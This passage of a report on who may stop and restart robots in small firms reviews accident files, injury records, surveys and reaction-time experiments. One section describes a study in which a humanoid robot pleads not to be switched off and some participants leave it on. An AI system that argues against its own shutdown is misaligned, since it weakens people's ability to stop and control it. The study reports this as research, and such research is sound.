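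The campaign may have helped, but two accidents are too few to show that it did. In the second accident, a person was just ahead of the rider who fell, and McCluskey's death had been in the news. Passengers had also used the button before the campaign. When an escalator at Boston's Back Bay station suddenly ran backwards and people fell on top of one another, a passenger found the stop button and pressed it, according to CBS News' *MBTA Says Inspectors Checked Escalator 3 Weeks Before It Malfunctioned*. The danger was probably much clearer there, with people screaming and piled up, than when one man lay at the bottom of an escalator before dawn.

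Perez writes that Washington's transit authority at first did not publicise its escalator stop buttons because it feared pranksters would press them and make riders fall. It ordered prominent signs only after a rider's clothing caught in an escalator and strangled the rider. A small workplace has little reason to avoid publicising its stop buttons, since its staff know one another and a prank would be easy to trace. The City of Cambridge's *Escalator Safety* (2026) advises noting where the buttons are while approaching an escalator. This advice would work just as well for a new employee walking past a robot for the first time.

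Even trained professionals with clear instructions often fail to stop when they should. Perez cites a flight safety study in which pilots abandoned only about 3% of unstable landing approaches, although the rules required them to abandon all of them. Warehouse pickers have much less training than pilots, so a line in the staff handbook permitting everyone to press the stop button is unlikely to be enough.

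### Few cases from small firms

None of these robot accidents is known to have happened in a firm with fewer than 50 staff. The case most likely to involve a small firm is British. The Crown Prosecution Service's *Company owner jailed and firm fined £700,000 after death of employee* (2023) reports that a robotic packing arm crushed a worker to death at a garden supplies company and that the owner went to prison. An owner-run company can have hundreds of employees, so the case is weak evidence about small firms, but it shows that an owner can be personally punished after a fatal robot accident.

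In 2002, the Massachusetts FACE Program investigated the death of a worker crushed by a shirt-pressing machine at a dry cleaner's. The machine was not a robot, but the firm was small. It employed five people, all of whom had worked there for at least eight years. An owner therefore cannot assume that long-serving staff who know a machine will be safe around it.

The larger problem is that accident files include only accidents. If the dock coordinator in Washington had pressed the button before kneeling down, there would have been nothing to investigate. The files therefore cannot show how often people stop a robot in time, or what share of automatic restarts hurt someone. They also cannot show whether small firms do better or worse than large ones, because that comparison requires injury records and a count of the firms that use robots.

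Longer lists of accidents also have limits as evidence. OSHA's *Accident Search Results* for the keyword "robot" include a death from natural causes. Perez analysed 1,213 incidents in which AI systems of all kinds caused harm, and found no stop in about 80% of them. Where a stop was possible but absent, physical systems such as vehicles and robots mostly lacked the technical means to stop, while other systems mostly lacked a person with clear authority to stop them. But two language models coded the incidents, and a database of harm leaves out cases where a stop prevented harm.

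Even a careful investigation depends on what evidence survives. Nobody saw the dock coordinator reach for the plastic, so investigators inferred what he did from his position, the plastic and the forklift's design. The Alabama plant had a camera and warning emails going back 20 months. Without them, investigators of Elsea's death might have described a new worker who forgot her lock and left out the supervisors who had walked in ahead of her without theirs.

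## Injury records and surveys: how small firms differ

Government agencies and insurers hold short descriptions of far more robot injuries than anyone has investigated in depth. These records give a fair idea of what people were doing when a robot hurt them, but they are much weaker evidence of whether small firms are more dangerous.

### Four counts of robot injuries

The US census of fatal work injuries covers employers of every size and draws on death certificates, medical examiners' reports and news reports. For most of the past thirty years it had no separate code for robots, so Layne (2023), in *Robot-related fatalities at work in the United States, 1992–2017*, searched its descriptions for words such as "robot", "driverless" and "laser guided", and read each match to confirm that a robot was involved. The search found 41 deaths in 26 years. In 32 of them, a robot moving under its own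 power came into contact with the victim. Layne believes the true total is higher, since the search missed any description that called the machine a "manipulator" or an "AMR" (autonomous mobile robot).

In *Robot-related injuries in the workplace*, Sanders, Şener and Chen (2024) identified 77 robot accidents from 2015 to 2022 in the severe injury reports that employers send to OSHA. Employers under federal OSHA must report every amputation, loss of an eye and admission to hospital, however small the firm. Stationary robots accounted for 54 of the accidents and caused 66 injuries, mainly finger amputations and fractures of the head and torso. Mobile robots accounted for the other 23 and caused 27 injuries, mainly broken legs and feet. The federal reports generally leave out states that run their own safety programmes, such as Michigan, where six of the 41 deaths in Layne's study occurred.

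*A new integrated hybrid technique for risk assessment in human-robot collaboration* (2026) reports, from OSHA injury data, that stationary robots often pinched or pinned people. Stopping the robot late still helps someone who is pinned, but it can't undo an injury such as a lost finger.

The Korean figures cover a wider range of injuries. *Critical Hazard Factors in the Risk Assessments of Industrial Robots* (Lee, Shin and Lim, 2021) covers 369 accidents from 2009 to 2019, using labour ministry statistics and investigation reports from the national safety agency. All but 14 happened in manufacturing. Robots caught or crushed people in 191 cases and collided with them in 134. The paper does not break down the accidents by firm size. It contains at least one error, naming 2007 as the year with the fewest accidents although its data begin in 2009. It also states that Korea has more than twice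 as many robot accidents as other OECD countries, but this is weak evidence of greater danger because Korean factories use an unusually large number of robots.

The Ohio data set is the largest and has the mildest injuries. Suresh and colleagues searched claims from 2001 to 2020 to the state's workers' compensation insurer, which covers about two-thirds of Ohio's workers. Their keyword search returned 2,399 candidates. Three reviewers read each one and found that 1,076 involved a robot. About 85% of the claimants needed only medical care or at most a week off work. Six claims for permanent total disability made up nearly half of the $8.3 million total cost.

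Many of the Ohio injuries had little to do with a moving robot. Overexertion, such as straining one's back while loading parts, caused 222 of them, and falls, slips and trips caused another 114. In 202 claims the robot had no power, so an emergency stop could hardly have prevented the injury.

Adding the four totals together would be misleading, because they cover overlapping years and different degrees of harm. They also miss different cases. Layne counted six robot deaths in Ohio between 1992 and 2017, but Suresh and colleagues found only one claim for death benefits between 2001 and 2020. Some of the six deaths may have happened before 2001, and others at very large employers, most of which insure themselves and so do not appear in the state's data.

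Mobile robots account for 6% of the Ohio claims, 17% of the US deaths and 30% of the severe accidents. The severe accidents are the most recent, so the higher share may reflect the spread of robot trucks, or it may reflect what counts as severe, since a truck that runs over a foot is likely to send someone to hospital. For a wholesaler with one pallet truck, the 23 severe accidents are probably the closest match, and they suggest that feet and legs need the most protection. MiR's warning that its scanner zones don't account for people's feet is worth repeating to new staff.

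### Jams, checks and repairs

At least 24 of the 41 US deaths happened during maintenance. The descriptions specify the type of maintenance in 17 of these cases, and 12 of the 17 were exception cases (clearing a jam, cleaning a sensor or finding a fault).

Layne treats these figures as minimums because the early descriptions were short. Maintenance appears in 8 of the 19 deaths up to 2004 and in 16 of the 22 after that. The increase is poor evidence that maintenance became more dangerous, since census staff had much more space for descriptions from 2011.

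In Korea, 43% of the accidents happened during maintenance and 11% during installation or preparation. The other 46% happened while the robot was in operation, but Lee and colleagues explain that these involved abnormal tasks, not ordinary production. Typical examples were removing foreign matter without stopping the robot properly, checking whether products were in good order, and dealing with an emergency when the robot suddenly moved. Lee and colleagues do not give a number for each, so it is unclear how many people were hurt because they did not stop the robot properly.

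These shares don't show whether an hour of maintenance is more dangerous than an hour of other work, because neither country's records include the hours spent on each. If maintenance took up a tenth of the hours that people spent near robots, the US death rate per hour would be (24 ÷ 0.1) ÷ (17 ÷ 0.9), or about 13 times the rate for other work. If it took up half of those hours, the rate would be only 1.4 times as high.

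The answer also depends on the type of robot. A fence keeps people away from a robot arm during normal production, so maintenance may be almost the only time anyone is within its reach. If so, the deaths would partly reflect when people were exposed rather than any special danger in the tasks. Either way, maintenance is when somebody has to be certain that a fenced arm is off. This conclusion applies less well to a truck that shares an aisle with people all day, and only 7 of the 41 deaths involved mobile robots.

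The deaths and the Korean accidents support a warning about jams and repairs. The Ohio claims can neither support nor contradict it, because Suresh and colleagues did not code what each person was doing. The claimants' occupations give only a faint hint. They include 56 machinery mechanics, 49 supervisors and 22 cleaners, who often approach a robot for reasons other than production. An owner who gives stop instructions only to the robot's operators would miss most of these workers. Sanders and colleagues looked for patterns in people's tasks but concluded that OSHA's reports need more structured and detailed descriptions.

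Lee and colleagues also attributed 237 of the 369 accidents to unsafe behaviour, including 148 to people entering dangerous places. This classification has the weakness Elish described, because it starts with the person nearest the robot. The researchers do link such behaviour to haste, heavy workloads and tight deadlines, but they based these links on their own analysis of the cases, and nobody measured how rushed the injured workers were.

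The accident category most relevant to restart authority is "random operation by others", which Lee and colleagues identify as the direct cause of 13 accidents, about one in 28. They connect it with vague job descriptions, missing procedures and poor communication. A firm can tackle this problem cheaply by settling who may restart the robot and making sure that nobody else does.

The researchers then compared the accidents with three risk assessments from Korean electronics manufacturers, each with more than 1,000 workers. Together, the assessments listed 70 hazards, 46 of them mechanical. According to Lee and colleagues, none considered the workers' stress or state of mind. Three assessments are too few to describe Korean industry, but if companies of that size leave out these factors, a supplier's template probably does too. A small firm could also ask who will clear a jam when an order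 is late and only one person is on shift.

### What the Ohio claims show about small firms

Of the 1,076 Ohio claims, 12 came from workplaces with up to 10 full-time equivalents and 114 from those with more than 10 but fewer than 50. A full-time equivalent is 2,000 hours of work a year. These 126 claims make up 11.7% of the total, or 12.2% excluding the 47 claims from workplaces of unknown size. Nearly two-thirds of all claims came from employers with 100 to 1,000 full-time equivalents.

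The US deaths show a similar pattern. Layne attributes 29 of the 41 to employers with more than 100 staff and 6 to those with 50 to 100, and lists the remaining 6 as "other/unknown". Firms with fewer than 50 staff therefore account for at most 6 of the deaths.

Most small firms have no robot, so as a group they would have few robot injuries even if the robots they do have were very dangerous. Neither result therefore shows that robots are safer in small firms. Suresh and colleagues could not calculate injury rates for any size of employer, because they lacked reliable staff numbers for all of them.

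Temporary workers make the Ohio figures even harder to interpret. Temporary employment agencies account for 114 claims, coincidentally the same number as workplaces with more than 10 and fewer than 50 full-time equivalents. In 98 of the agency claims, the person was working in a manufacturing setting. The agency is the employer on these claims, so the recorded size is presumably the agency's. If a robot injured a temporary worker in a workshop with nine staff, the claim could appear under an employer with several hundred. The true share for small workplaces may therefore be higher than 11.7%, but it is impossible to tell from these figures by how much.

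Agency workers make up more than a tenth of all claims, which is enough to take seriously even without an injury rate. Suresh and colleagues note that these workers often know the workplace less well and have had too little safety training. A small firm that takes on agency workers for the Christmas rush should show them the stop button before they start.

The researchers labelled 815 of the Ohio claims, or 76%, as "collaborative", a label that covers work such as assembly, welding and material handling in which people and robots share a workspace. The figure does not mean that the new generation of fenceless robot arms caused three-quarters of the injuries. The claims go back to 2001, when robots built for fenceless work were rare, and welders are the largest occupational group among the claimants. For more than half of the claims, the description does not make clear whether the robot had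 a cage.

Small firms may also report fewer of their injuries. Suresh and colleagues mention that some workers do not file claims because they fear retaliation or do not understand the system. Fear of retaliation could well be stronger in a firm of nine, where the owner knows who filed every claim.

National records have a different gap because US employers that had no more than ten employees at any time in the previous year generally do not have to keep OSHA's injury log. They must still report deaths and severe injuries, but a crushed finger that needs only stitches may not appear in federal records. Not all larger employers send in their logs either, because OSHA's electronic reporting rules apply only to certain establishments. OSHA received 2024 summaries from more than 390,000 establishments, covering nearly 1.5 million injuries and illnesses. The Ohio claims come from an insurer, so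 this gap does not affect them.

### How many robots small firms have

Turning injury counts into risks requires knowing how many robots firms of each size use. Surveys instead report how many firms use any robots. Daily Sabah's *EU data 7 percent of enterprises used robots last year* (2019) gives 2018 results from Eurostat, the EU's statistics office. Spain's statistics office, INE, has published a similar breakdown.

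| Number of staff | EU firms that use robots, 2018 | Spanish firms that use robots |
|---|---|---|
| 10 to 49 | 5% | 7.4% |
| 50 to 249 | 12% | 14.4% |
| 250 or more | 25% | 24.6% |

In the EU in 2018, a large firm was five times as likely as a small one to have a robot. The Eurostat figures cover only firms with at least 10 employees, so they exclude the nine-person wholesaler. Eurofound, the EU agency that studies working conditions, reports in *Automation, AI and the future of work* that large firms and manufacturers still account for most robot use, and that service robots are at an early stage, particularly in small and medium-sized firms.

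These percentages are of limited use because each firm counts once, whether it has one robot or two hundred. For example, suppose 500 small firms and 75 larger ones in a region use robots, and the small firms account for about 12% of the injury claims, as in Ohio.

| Robots in each small firm | Robots in each larger firm | Small firms' share of all robots | Claims per robot in small firms, compared with larger ones |
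|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 12% | About the same |
| 2 | 50 | 21% | About half |
| 1 | 100 | 6% | About double |

The same claims fit all three rows, so small firms could be safer than large ones, equally safe or twice as dangerous. Adding one robot per small firm changes the result. Even a count of robots would not show how many hours people spend beside them. Someone in a small workshop may work next to a single robot arm all day, while a car plant may keep fifty arms behind fences.

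The US Census Bureau's Annual Business Survey has asked firms whether they use robots. Knowing the share of firms that do would not answer the Ohio question, for the reasons above. A proper comparison needs the number of robots, and ideally the hours people spend near them, broken down by employer size and covering the same state and years as the claims.

The missing numbers also weaken the most encouraging result from Ohio. Between 2001 and 2020, robot claims fell by 51% overall, and from 68 a year to 23 in manufacturing. Suresh and colleagues suggest that better safety standards may have contributed. Robot use grew over those years, so claims per robot probably did fall. But the decline could also reflect fewer factory jobs or more employers insuring themselves, and it does not show whether claims also fell at small firms.

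### How small firms manage safety

ESENER is the main European survey of safety management. EU-OSHA, the EU's agency for safety and health at work, runs it every few years. It surveys the people "who know best about health and safety" in each workplace, according to EU-OSHA's *First findings of the Fourth European Survey of Enterprises*. In a firm of nine people, that person is often the owner.

EU-OSHA's *ESENER 2019 Policy brief* (2020) shows that the smaller a workplace is, the more likely it is to report no risk factors. The agency thinks that in many cases the people answering are unaware of what counts as a risk, and it does not conclude that small workplaces are safer. For example, an owner who has never seen a pallet truck start by itself may sincerely report that it is harmless.

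EU-OSHA's *Prolonged sitting, psychosocial risks and digitalisation top workplace safety and health concerns* reports that, in the 2024 survey, 43% of workplaces covered digital technology in their risk assessments and 42% offered training in its use. Among workplaces with at least one digital technology, 35% consulted their staff about its effects on safety and health, up from 24% in 2019.

These averages cover workplaces of all sizes and count ordinary computers as well as robots as digital technology, so they do not show how many small firms have assessed the risks of a robot. Few small firms have one, and a figure for those that do could rest on very few answers, especially for a single country. EU-OSHA's *ESENER 2024 Technical report* (2025) lists the number of interviews by country, sector and size, which lets a reader check this before relying on a breakdown.

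None of these percentages measures who may stop or restart a robot either. The consultation figure comes closest, because an employer that never discusses its robot with the staff has probably not told them that they may stop it when an order is late. An owner can learn more than the survey does by spending ten minutes asking each person separately whether they may stop the robot and who may restart it. If the answers differ, the firm has not settled the matter, even if its handbook has a rule.

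More detailed evidence from small firms comes from Ohio, where the state insurer helps employers buy equipment meant to make work safer. In *Case studies of robots and automation as health/safety interventions*, Lowe, Hayden and colleagues (2022) reviewed 63 such purchases, funded by grants awarded from 2003 to 2016. Only 17 were industrial robots, while 29 were computer-controlled machine tools and 17 were other automated systems, such as bottling lines.

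About 56% of the 63 employers had 50 or fewer staff, but the first four robot projects described in Lowe and colleagues' supplement took place at companies with more than 100. Two of those companies had more than 250.

The robots seem to have reduced physical strain. Six of the 17 projects reported a measured reduction in the risk of muscle and joint injuries, and nine more reported an improvement without complete measurements. In one of them, a robot arm took over sanding metal cylinders, a job that had required about 68 parts an hour over a ten-hour shift. The score for strain on the worker's arms and shoulders fell from 18 to 6. A firm's concerns about stop buttons can be weighed against the harm the manual job may already have been doing.

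In the case studies, only five of the 17 grant applications for robots mentioned a new risk, which in each case was the need for additional guards. The other 12 mentioned none, which resembles the ESENER finding about workplaces that report no risks. None of the final reports described an injury from the new risks that applicants had foreseen. But Lowe and colleagues warn that these reports may be too positive, because employers wrote them, usually after a year, for the organisation that had paid part of the cost. They also excluded about a fifth of grant recipients because their final reports were missing or incomplete.

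The robots cost an average of about $78,000 at 2016 prices, excluding two unusually large projects, and the grant paid up to $40,000. A firm that has to pay the full price may be tempted to save on guards, extra stop buttons or training. Employers in the programme also tended to have slightly more injury claims than similar firms, so they may not be typical.

In nearly all the cases where productivity rose, the employer needed fewer people for the same output, which can leave fewer people nearby to stop a robot. A snack food company needed three fewer workers for every two packing lines it automated. A die-casting company bought two robots to tend its machines, then extended casting to three eight-hour shifts a day and counted running the machines without an operator as a saving. Robots still jam at night, though, and the person who comes to clear the jam may be alone.

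## Experiments on how people react when a robot must be stopped

Injury records leave out people who pressed the emergency stop in time to prevent an injury. In an experiment, researchers can make a robot go wrong on purpose and record what every participant does. But the participants are usually laboratory volunteers who expect something to happen. None of these experiments tested a real emergency stop in a small workplace while an order was waiting and the owner was out.

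### Noticing a wrong movement and hitting the button

Much of this research dates from the 1980s, when standards bodies were deciding how fast a robot arm may move while someone programs it at close range. *A Model of Human Reaction Time to Dangerous Robot Arm Movements* (Helander, Karwan and Etherton, 1987) describes a Japanese experiment in which people pressed a button on a teach pendant, the handheld unit for programming a robot, to make an arm rise. The arm moved towards them instead, as if they had pressed the wrong button. On average they took 0.53 seconds to press stop. A reaction two standard deviations slower than average took 1.42 seconds.

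Helander and colleagues then ran a pilot experiment with nine men aged 20 to 60. Each man watched a robot arm move back and forth 20 to 30 times at a set speed and had to hit a palm button if the arm went past its target, which it did three times at random. At 15 centimetres per second, the men reacted in about 0.40 seconds and the arm overran by 6 centimetres. At 45 centimetres per second, the movement was easier to notice and they reacted in about 0.25 seconds, but the arm overran by 10.9 centimetres.

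These men had nothing else to do and knew exactly which movement to look for. *A study of human performance in the event of an unexpected robot* (Beauchamp, 1989) tested conditions closer to those in a workshop, with five students and four industrial workers doing another task while they monitored a robot. The robot travelled further before they stopped it if the other task was more demanding, the robot was faster, or the wrong movement began at the edge of their vision. It also travelled further in very dim light (10 lux), but brightening the room beyond 100 lux made no difference. Nine participants are too few to give reliable sizes for these effects, but the direction of the effects is still a good reason not to rely on a busy packer to stop a truck that approaches from the side.

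Beauchamp recommended a limit of 17 centimetres per second for work near robots without a dead-man switch, which stops the robot when the person lets go. The Japanese recommendation was 14, while the American standard allowed 25, still the robot standard's limit for reduced speed. The reaction times from the Japanese experiment give these distances:

| Arm speed | Travel during an average reaction (0.53 s) | Travel during a slow reaction (1.42 s) |
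|---|---|---|
| 14 cm/s | 7 cm | 20 cm |
| 17 cm/s | 9 cm | 24 cm |
| 25 cm/s | 13 cm | 36 cm |

Someone programming a robot arm may put their face 20 to 30 centimetres from it to see clearly. An arm moving at 25 centimetres per second would hit a person with slow reactions before they pressed the button. Some reactions take longer than 1.42 seconds, so Helander and colleagues are too optimistic in suggesting that the Japanese limit could protect any operator who tried to stop the robot.

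A person may also not react at all. *Safe manual control of slow-moving industrial robots* (1987) suggests that the main problem may be whether a technician absorbed in a task notices the movement. It also cites a study of 170 cases, 145 of which involved a sudden unprogrammed start, an uncontrolled movement, or a robot or connected machine that nobody had stopped. An average reaction time leaves out people who never react, so a supplier who quotes one should also give the share of movements that people missed.

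The position of a stop button makes a small difference once somebody has decided to press it. In *Experimental Evaluation of Emergency Stop Buttons on Hand-Held Teach Pendants* (Collins, 1989), twelve men aged 21 to 30 stood behind a plywood barrier and kept their fingers on a touch pad while they watched a robot arm. When the arm moved erratically, they let go of the pad and pressed a stop button on the same pendant. Collins compared ten button positions and two sizes, and timed only the hand movement.

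The fastest average was 0.110 seconds, for a one-inch button on the front of the pendant, and the slowest was 0.169 seconds, for a half-inch button on the left side. At 25 centimetres per second, the arm moves only 1.5 centimetres further in the extra time. A large button on the front is worth having, but it will not make up for a robot that moves too fast or a worker who is looking elsewhere.

The hand has further to go if the button is not on a pendant. Helander and colleagues propose estimating the time with Fitts' law, a formula for aimed movements:

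T<sub>m</sub> = I × log₂(D/S + 0.5)

D is the distance from the hand to the button, S is the button's size, and I is a constant of about 0.07 to 0.12 seconds. For a 4-centimetre button 40 centimetres away, the formula gives roughly 0.24 to 0.41 seconds. It does not cover walking, so it cannot be used for a button on the far side of a truck.

People's sense of danger is a poor guide to how much time they have. Karwowski, Parsaei and colleagues (1992), in *Estimation of Safe Distance from the Robot Arm as a Guide*, asked people to choose a safe distance from a moving robot arm. At those distances, people rated speeds from 20 to 40 centimetres per second as about equally dangerous. Over the same range, the overrun in the pilot experiment by Helander and colleagues grew by roughly half.

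More recent work from NIOSH concerns how safe people feel. In *Effects of Robot Arm Design and Movement Speed During Human-Robot Interaction* (2025), surprise and fear rose slightly with the arm's speed. *Perceived Safety During Human-Robot Interaction with an Autonomous Mobile Robot* (2026) varied the robot's shelf height, speed and path in a simulated loading and unloading task. Speed and path had the largest effects overall. These studies can help a firm choose a speed that staff will tolerate, but staff who feel safe beside a robot may still be unable to stop it.

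### Letting go or gripping harder

A three-position enabling switch removes the need to reach for a button. The person holds the switch lightly in its middle position, which lets the robot move. Letting go or squeezing hard stops the robot. With an older two-position switch, a frightened person who tightens their grip keeps the robot running.

Enabling switches have a third position because people in an emergency may either let go of an object or hold on tighter, according to tests mentioned in a note to the American robot standard. The switch manual *Operation of enabling switches* reproduces the note. *Development and its application of Three-Position Enabling Switch considering Safety in Ergonomics*, by Miyauchi, Fukui and colleagues, also cites it and mentions checks at Japan's industrial safety institute. Neither source reports how many people took part in the tests or how many reacted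 each way.

The case for the switch doesn't depend on those numbers, since it handles both letting go and squeezing. A third possible reaction, freezing without changing grip, matters more because it leaves the robot enabled. A test that only compared letting go with squeezing would miss it.

Miyauchi and colleagues, who work for the switch maker IDEC, focus on grip force. The middle position has to be easy to hold because programming a robot can take a whole day. Their newer switch needs about 3 newtons to hold it there and about 25 newtons, roughly the weight of a 2.5-kilogram bag, to push it through to the stop position. An earlier model needed about 15 newtons to push through. A tired programmer will keep stopping the robot by accident if the push-through force is too low, but someone with a weak grip may not stop it when startled if the force is too high.

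A small firm can check this when the robot arrives by having everyone who will use the switch squeeze it hard while the arm moves slowly with nobody in reach. They should then relax their grip and confirm that the robot stays stopped, because the international electrical standard does not allow the switch to enable the robot again when it returns to the middle position. The switch protects whoever is holding it. Under the American rule that Miyauchi and colleagues quote, anyone else inside the restricted area during programming needs their own switch.

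### Leaving a robot on and following a faulty one

People who have noticed a problem and can reach the button may still hold back. Horstmann and colleagues (2018), in *Do a robot's social skills and its objection discourage interaction partners from switching the robot off?*, analysed how 85 people behaved when told they could, if they liked, switch off Nao, a small humanoid robot they had each spent some time with. The robot begged about half of them not to switch it off and said it was afraid of the dark.

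Of the 43 people who heard this plea, 13 left the robot on. Everyone in the comparison group, which heard no plea, switched it off. Those who switched it off despite the plea took about twice as long as the comparison group.

The 30% figure (13 out of 43) is not an estimate of how many workers would leave a dangerous robot running, because nobody was at risk, participants were free to choose, and some may have taken the plea as a hint about what the researchers wanted. The delay is more relevant to a workplace, since even one extra second matters when a robot is moving. An employer buying a robot that talks should ask the supplier to make sure it never comments on being stopped.

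People can treat a robot as more than a machine even when it does not talk. The die-casting operator whose death in 1984 led to the first NIOSH alert had nicknamed his robot "Robby", according to Sanderson and colleagues. They suggest that seeing a robot this way could draw a worker's attention to teamwork with it and away from safety. This is speculation from one case, and naming a machine does not necessarily make people careless around it.

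Robinette and colleagues (2016) studied misplaced trust in robots in *Overtrust of Robots in Emergency Evacuation Scenarios*. A robot guided 26 people to a meeting room, making obvious navigation mistakes with half of them. An alarm then sounded and the corridor filled with artificial smoke. All 26 followed the robot towards an unfamiliar exit, including those who had seen it make mistakes, although they could have left the way they came in.

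Wagner (2021), in *Robot-Guided Evacuation as a Paradigm for Human-Robot Interaction Research*, argues that evacuation is a distinctive way to study how people and robots interact. Evacuation is an imperfect model for stopping a robot, because people in a smoky corridor are looking for directions and may reasonably assume that an emergency robot has information they lack. A worker beside a pallet truck is deciding whether to stop it. Still, the experiment suggests that people who see a robot fail once may not distrust it minutes later, so an owner should not assume that last week's near miss has taught everyone to be careful.

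### Watching several robots while doing other work

In a small firm, whoever supervises the robots usually has another job. One solution is for each robot to signal when it needs help, so that nobody has to watch all the time. Hoque and colleagues (2021) tested this with a method called *ThriftyDAgger*.

The robot learns a task from human demonstrations and asks for help when the situation seems unfamiliar or when it is unlikely to complete the task. To detect unfamiliar situations, it compares the actions proposed by several separately trained copies of its control model. If the actions differ widely, the situation is probably new. A second model estimates how likely the robot is to complete the task. The thresholds for asking depend on how much human help the firm is willing to provide.

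Ten people each supervised three simulated robots while playing a memory game. *ThriftyDAgger*, a way for robots to ask for help, improved the people's performance by 58% and the robots' by 80% compared with the next best method. The experiment compared ways of asking for help and did not vary the number of robots, so it does not show whether one person can safely manage three robots, let alone six. It also did not require participants to protect anyone from a moving machine.

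The budget for human help is also a weak point. If the owner sets it at 5% of the robot's time and the robot is in trouble for 10%, the robot cannot ask for help during some of that trouble. In their survey of AI-driven robots in *Physical AI*, Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026) note that fewer interventions may reduce cost, but withholding necessary help can undermine safety. A sensible owner would limit how often the robot asks for help with its work without limiting how often it can stop.

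A robot also has to recognise that something is wrong before it can call for help. Gao and colleagues give the example of a gripper that closes without securing a cup. The position estimate may be out of date, the grip may be unsuitable, or the movement may have come too late. The person who answers the call needs to know more than "grasp failed", especially if they have just been serving a customer.

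Too many calls also cause trouble, because people learn to answer slowly when most warnings are false. Beauchamp's result on demanding tasks suggests that the person supervising the robot may be slowest to react when their other work is hardest, which in a small firm is often when the robot is busiest.

### Whether training makes people stop sooner

None of these experiments compared trained people with untrained ones, or measured people before and after a drill. The participants had also practised, which makes the results look better than real life. Collins had each man make twenty practice stops before the timing began, and Helander and colleagues gave each participant two practice overruns. This is good experimental method, because people who are still learning during the test would distort the comparison. But a new employee's first emergency stop may be the one that matters, and these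 experiments did not time anyone's first attempt.

Shortly before his death, the die-casting operator took a course that specifically warned him against entering the robot's area while it was running. Sanderson and colleagues nonetheless recommend refresher courses, including for experienced workers, along with strict enforcement and a supervisor who can see the work.

The rescue also went badly. A colleague found him only after hearing an air hose hiss for 10 to 15 minutes. His co-workers tried several times to free him with the robot's teach pendant but failed. The director of manufacturing managed it only with a pendant from another robot. A drill should therefore continue after somebody presses the emergency stop and include freeing a person without restarting the robot's job.

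*Safe manual control of slow-moving industrial robots* suggests training aids that show people how limited their reactions are at different speeds. A small firm could make one with an unloaded truck, a marked floor and a cardboard box in place of a colleague. The supplier drives the truck at walking pace with everyone clear of its path, and each employee presses the stop on a signal, then sees how far the truck has gone. This would teach people not to trust their reactions, which is probably more useful than training them to react a tenth of a second faster.

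### An easier way to interrupt a robot

Thomas Herrmann, a researcher at Ruhr University Bochum in Germany, offers a different explanation for why people hold back. In *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI*, a 2025 book chapter also posted as a preprint in July 2026, he argues that people tend to avoid an emergency stop because it can cause a costly interruption and a slow restart. They find a workaround or let the machine carry on. He proposes "intervenability", which means giving people easy ways to temporarily change what an automated system is doing without shutting it down.

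In the simplest example, a driver pauses automatic parking while a group of children passes. In another, a lorry's brake assistant reacts when a car cuts in from a slip road. Some drivers switch the assistant off and forget to switch it on again. Herrmann proposes a button that suspends the assistant for a set time. The assistant then comes back on and signals that it has done so.

These examples make the argument plausible but do not test it. Herrmann ranks six levels of intervention by mental effort, from pausing a system to adjusting several connected processes at once, and acknowledges that the ranking comes from theory, not new experiments. The chapter does not measure how often workers avoid an emergency stop or whether an easier control changes this.

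Helander and colleagues made much the same prediction in 1987. They used signal detection theory, which describes how people choose between acting and waiting when they are unsure. In its standard form, the theory sets a threshold for pressing the button:

β = ((1 − p) ÷ p) × ((a + c) ÷ (b + d))

Here p is the chance that an odd movement is dangerous, b is the loss from failing to stop a dangerous robot, and c is the loss from stopping a safe one. The benefits are a for leaving a safe robot alone and d for stopping a dangerous one. Pressing the stop button is worthwhile when what the worker sees is at least β times as likely to come from a dangerous robot as from a safe one.

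Suppose that one odd movement in 100 is dangerous, that an injury is as bad as 10,000 minutes of lost work, and that a and d are zero. If a restart takes 2 minutes, β is 99 × 2 ÷ 10,000, or about 0.02, so the worker should press even on very weak evidence. If a restart takes 20 minutes, β rises to about 0.2, and the worker should still press when the evidence is doubtful. But if the worker believes that only one odd movement in 10,000 is dangerous, β is about 2 for the 2-minute restart and 20 for the 20-minute one. A slow restart therefore does most harm when people think the robot is nearly always safe, as they will after months of uneventful work.

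The formula shows how the time and effort of restarting could lead to missed stops, but it isn't evidence that this happens. Helander and colleagues note that people usually adjust their thresholds less than the theory predicts, and that managers can change the balance through instructions and feedback. They warn that pressure to "keep the line moving" may set the threshold too high. An owner can act on this without buying anything, by thanking people for needless stops and making the restart quicker without skipping the check.

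An easy pause has risks that don't appear in Herrmann's examples. A brake assistant that switches itself back on protects the driver again, but a pallet truck that does so puts the people around it back in danger. Herrmann allows either the person or the system to end an intervention. As the Washington accident showed, that would be dangerous for someone kneeling under the forks, so a pause on a workplace robot should last until a person ends it.

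Workers may also confuse the controls. Helander and Karwan (1987) observed that operators find a robot's different stop conditions hard to tell apart. If staff pause a truck thirty times a day and press its emergency stop once a year, they may press pause out of habit when a colleague is trapped. The pause may then fail because it depends on the software that caused the problem. Putting the two controls in clearly different places and running a drill in which the pause does not work should both help.

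The easy pause still needs a proper trial, which should measure how often people stop a robot too late or not at all rather than how much they like the new button. *A Robot Safety Experiment Varying Robot Speed and Contrast with Human Decision* provides a starting point. It recorded missed movements and overrun distance as nine men aged 20 to 30 tried to stop a robot arm. A workplace trial could give one group an emergency stop and a pause, give another only the emergency stop, and make restarting slow for half of each group. It should include some unexpected emergencies in which only the emergency stop works, because an easy pause could lead people to stop the robot more often in ordinary work but react more slowly in an emergency.

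## How robots in service are stopped and helped

Unlike the planned mistakes in experiments, failures of robots in service happen around customers, passengers and staff who are busy with other things. The best records of what happens after these failures are a public database of harm from AI systems and the disclosures of companies that run driverless cars. Both cover cars and software far better than pallet trucks.

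### What stopped the AI systems in 1,213 incidents

Perez's finding that nothing stopped the system in about 80% of harmful incidents is based on the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue run by a nonprofit. Perez took its 1,480 incidents from 2003 to 2026, used 80 to develop the coding rules, and had two language models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, code the other 1,400 separately. The models first judged whether AI was central to the harm, and 187 incidents were excluded because it was not. They then recorded what, if anything, stopped the system in the remaining 1,213 incidents, and whether a stop would have been feasible.

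The models agreed on 91% of incidents for the first question, 80% for the second and 60% for the third. Some of this agreement is due to chance. Most incidents involve no stop, so two coders who guessed in the same proportions would agree on the second question about 63% of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this, on a scale where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Kappa was 0.47, 0.46 and 0.32 for the three questions, which is moderate at best.

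Perez settled most disagreements between the two models by rules written after a preview of 200 incidents, and personally decided those about physical harm or highly autonomous systems. A recheck of 24 difficult incidents on which the models had agreed led to five corrections.

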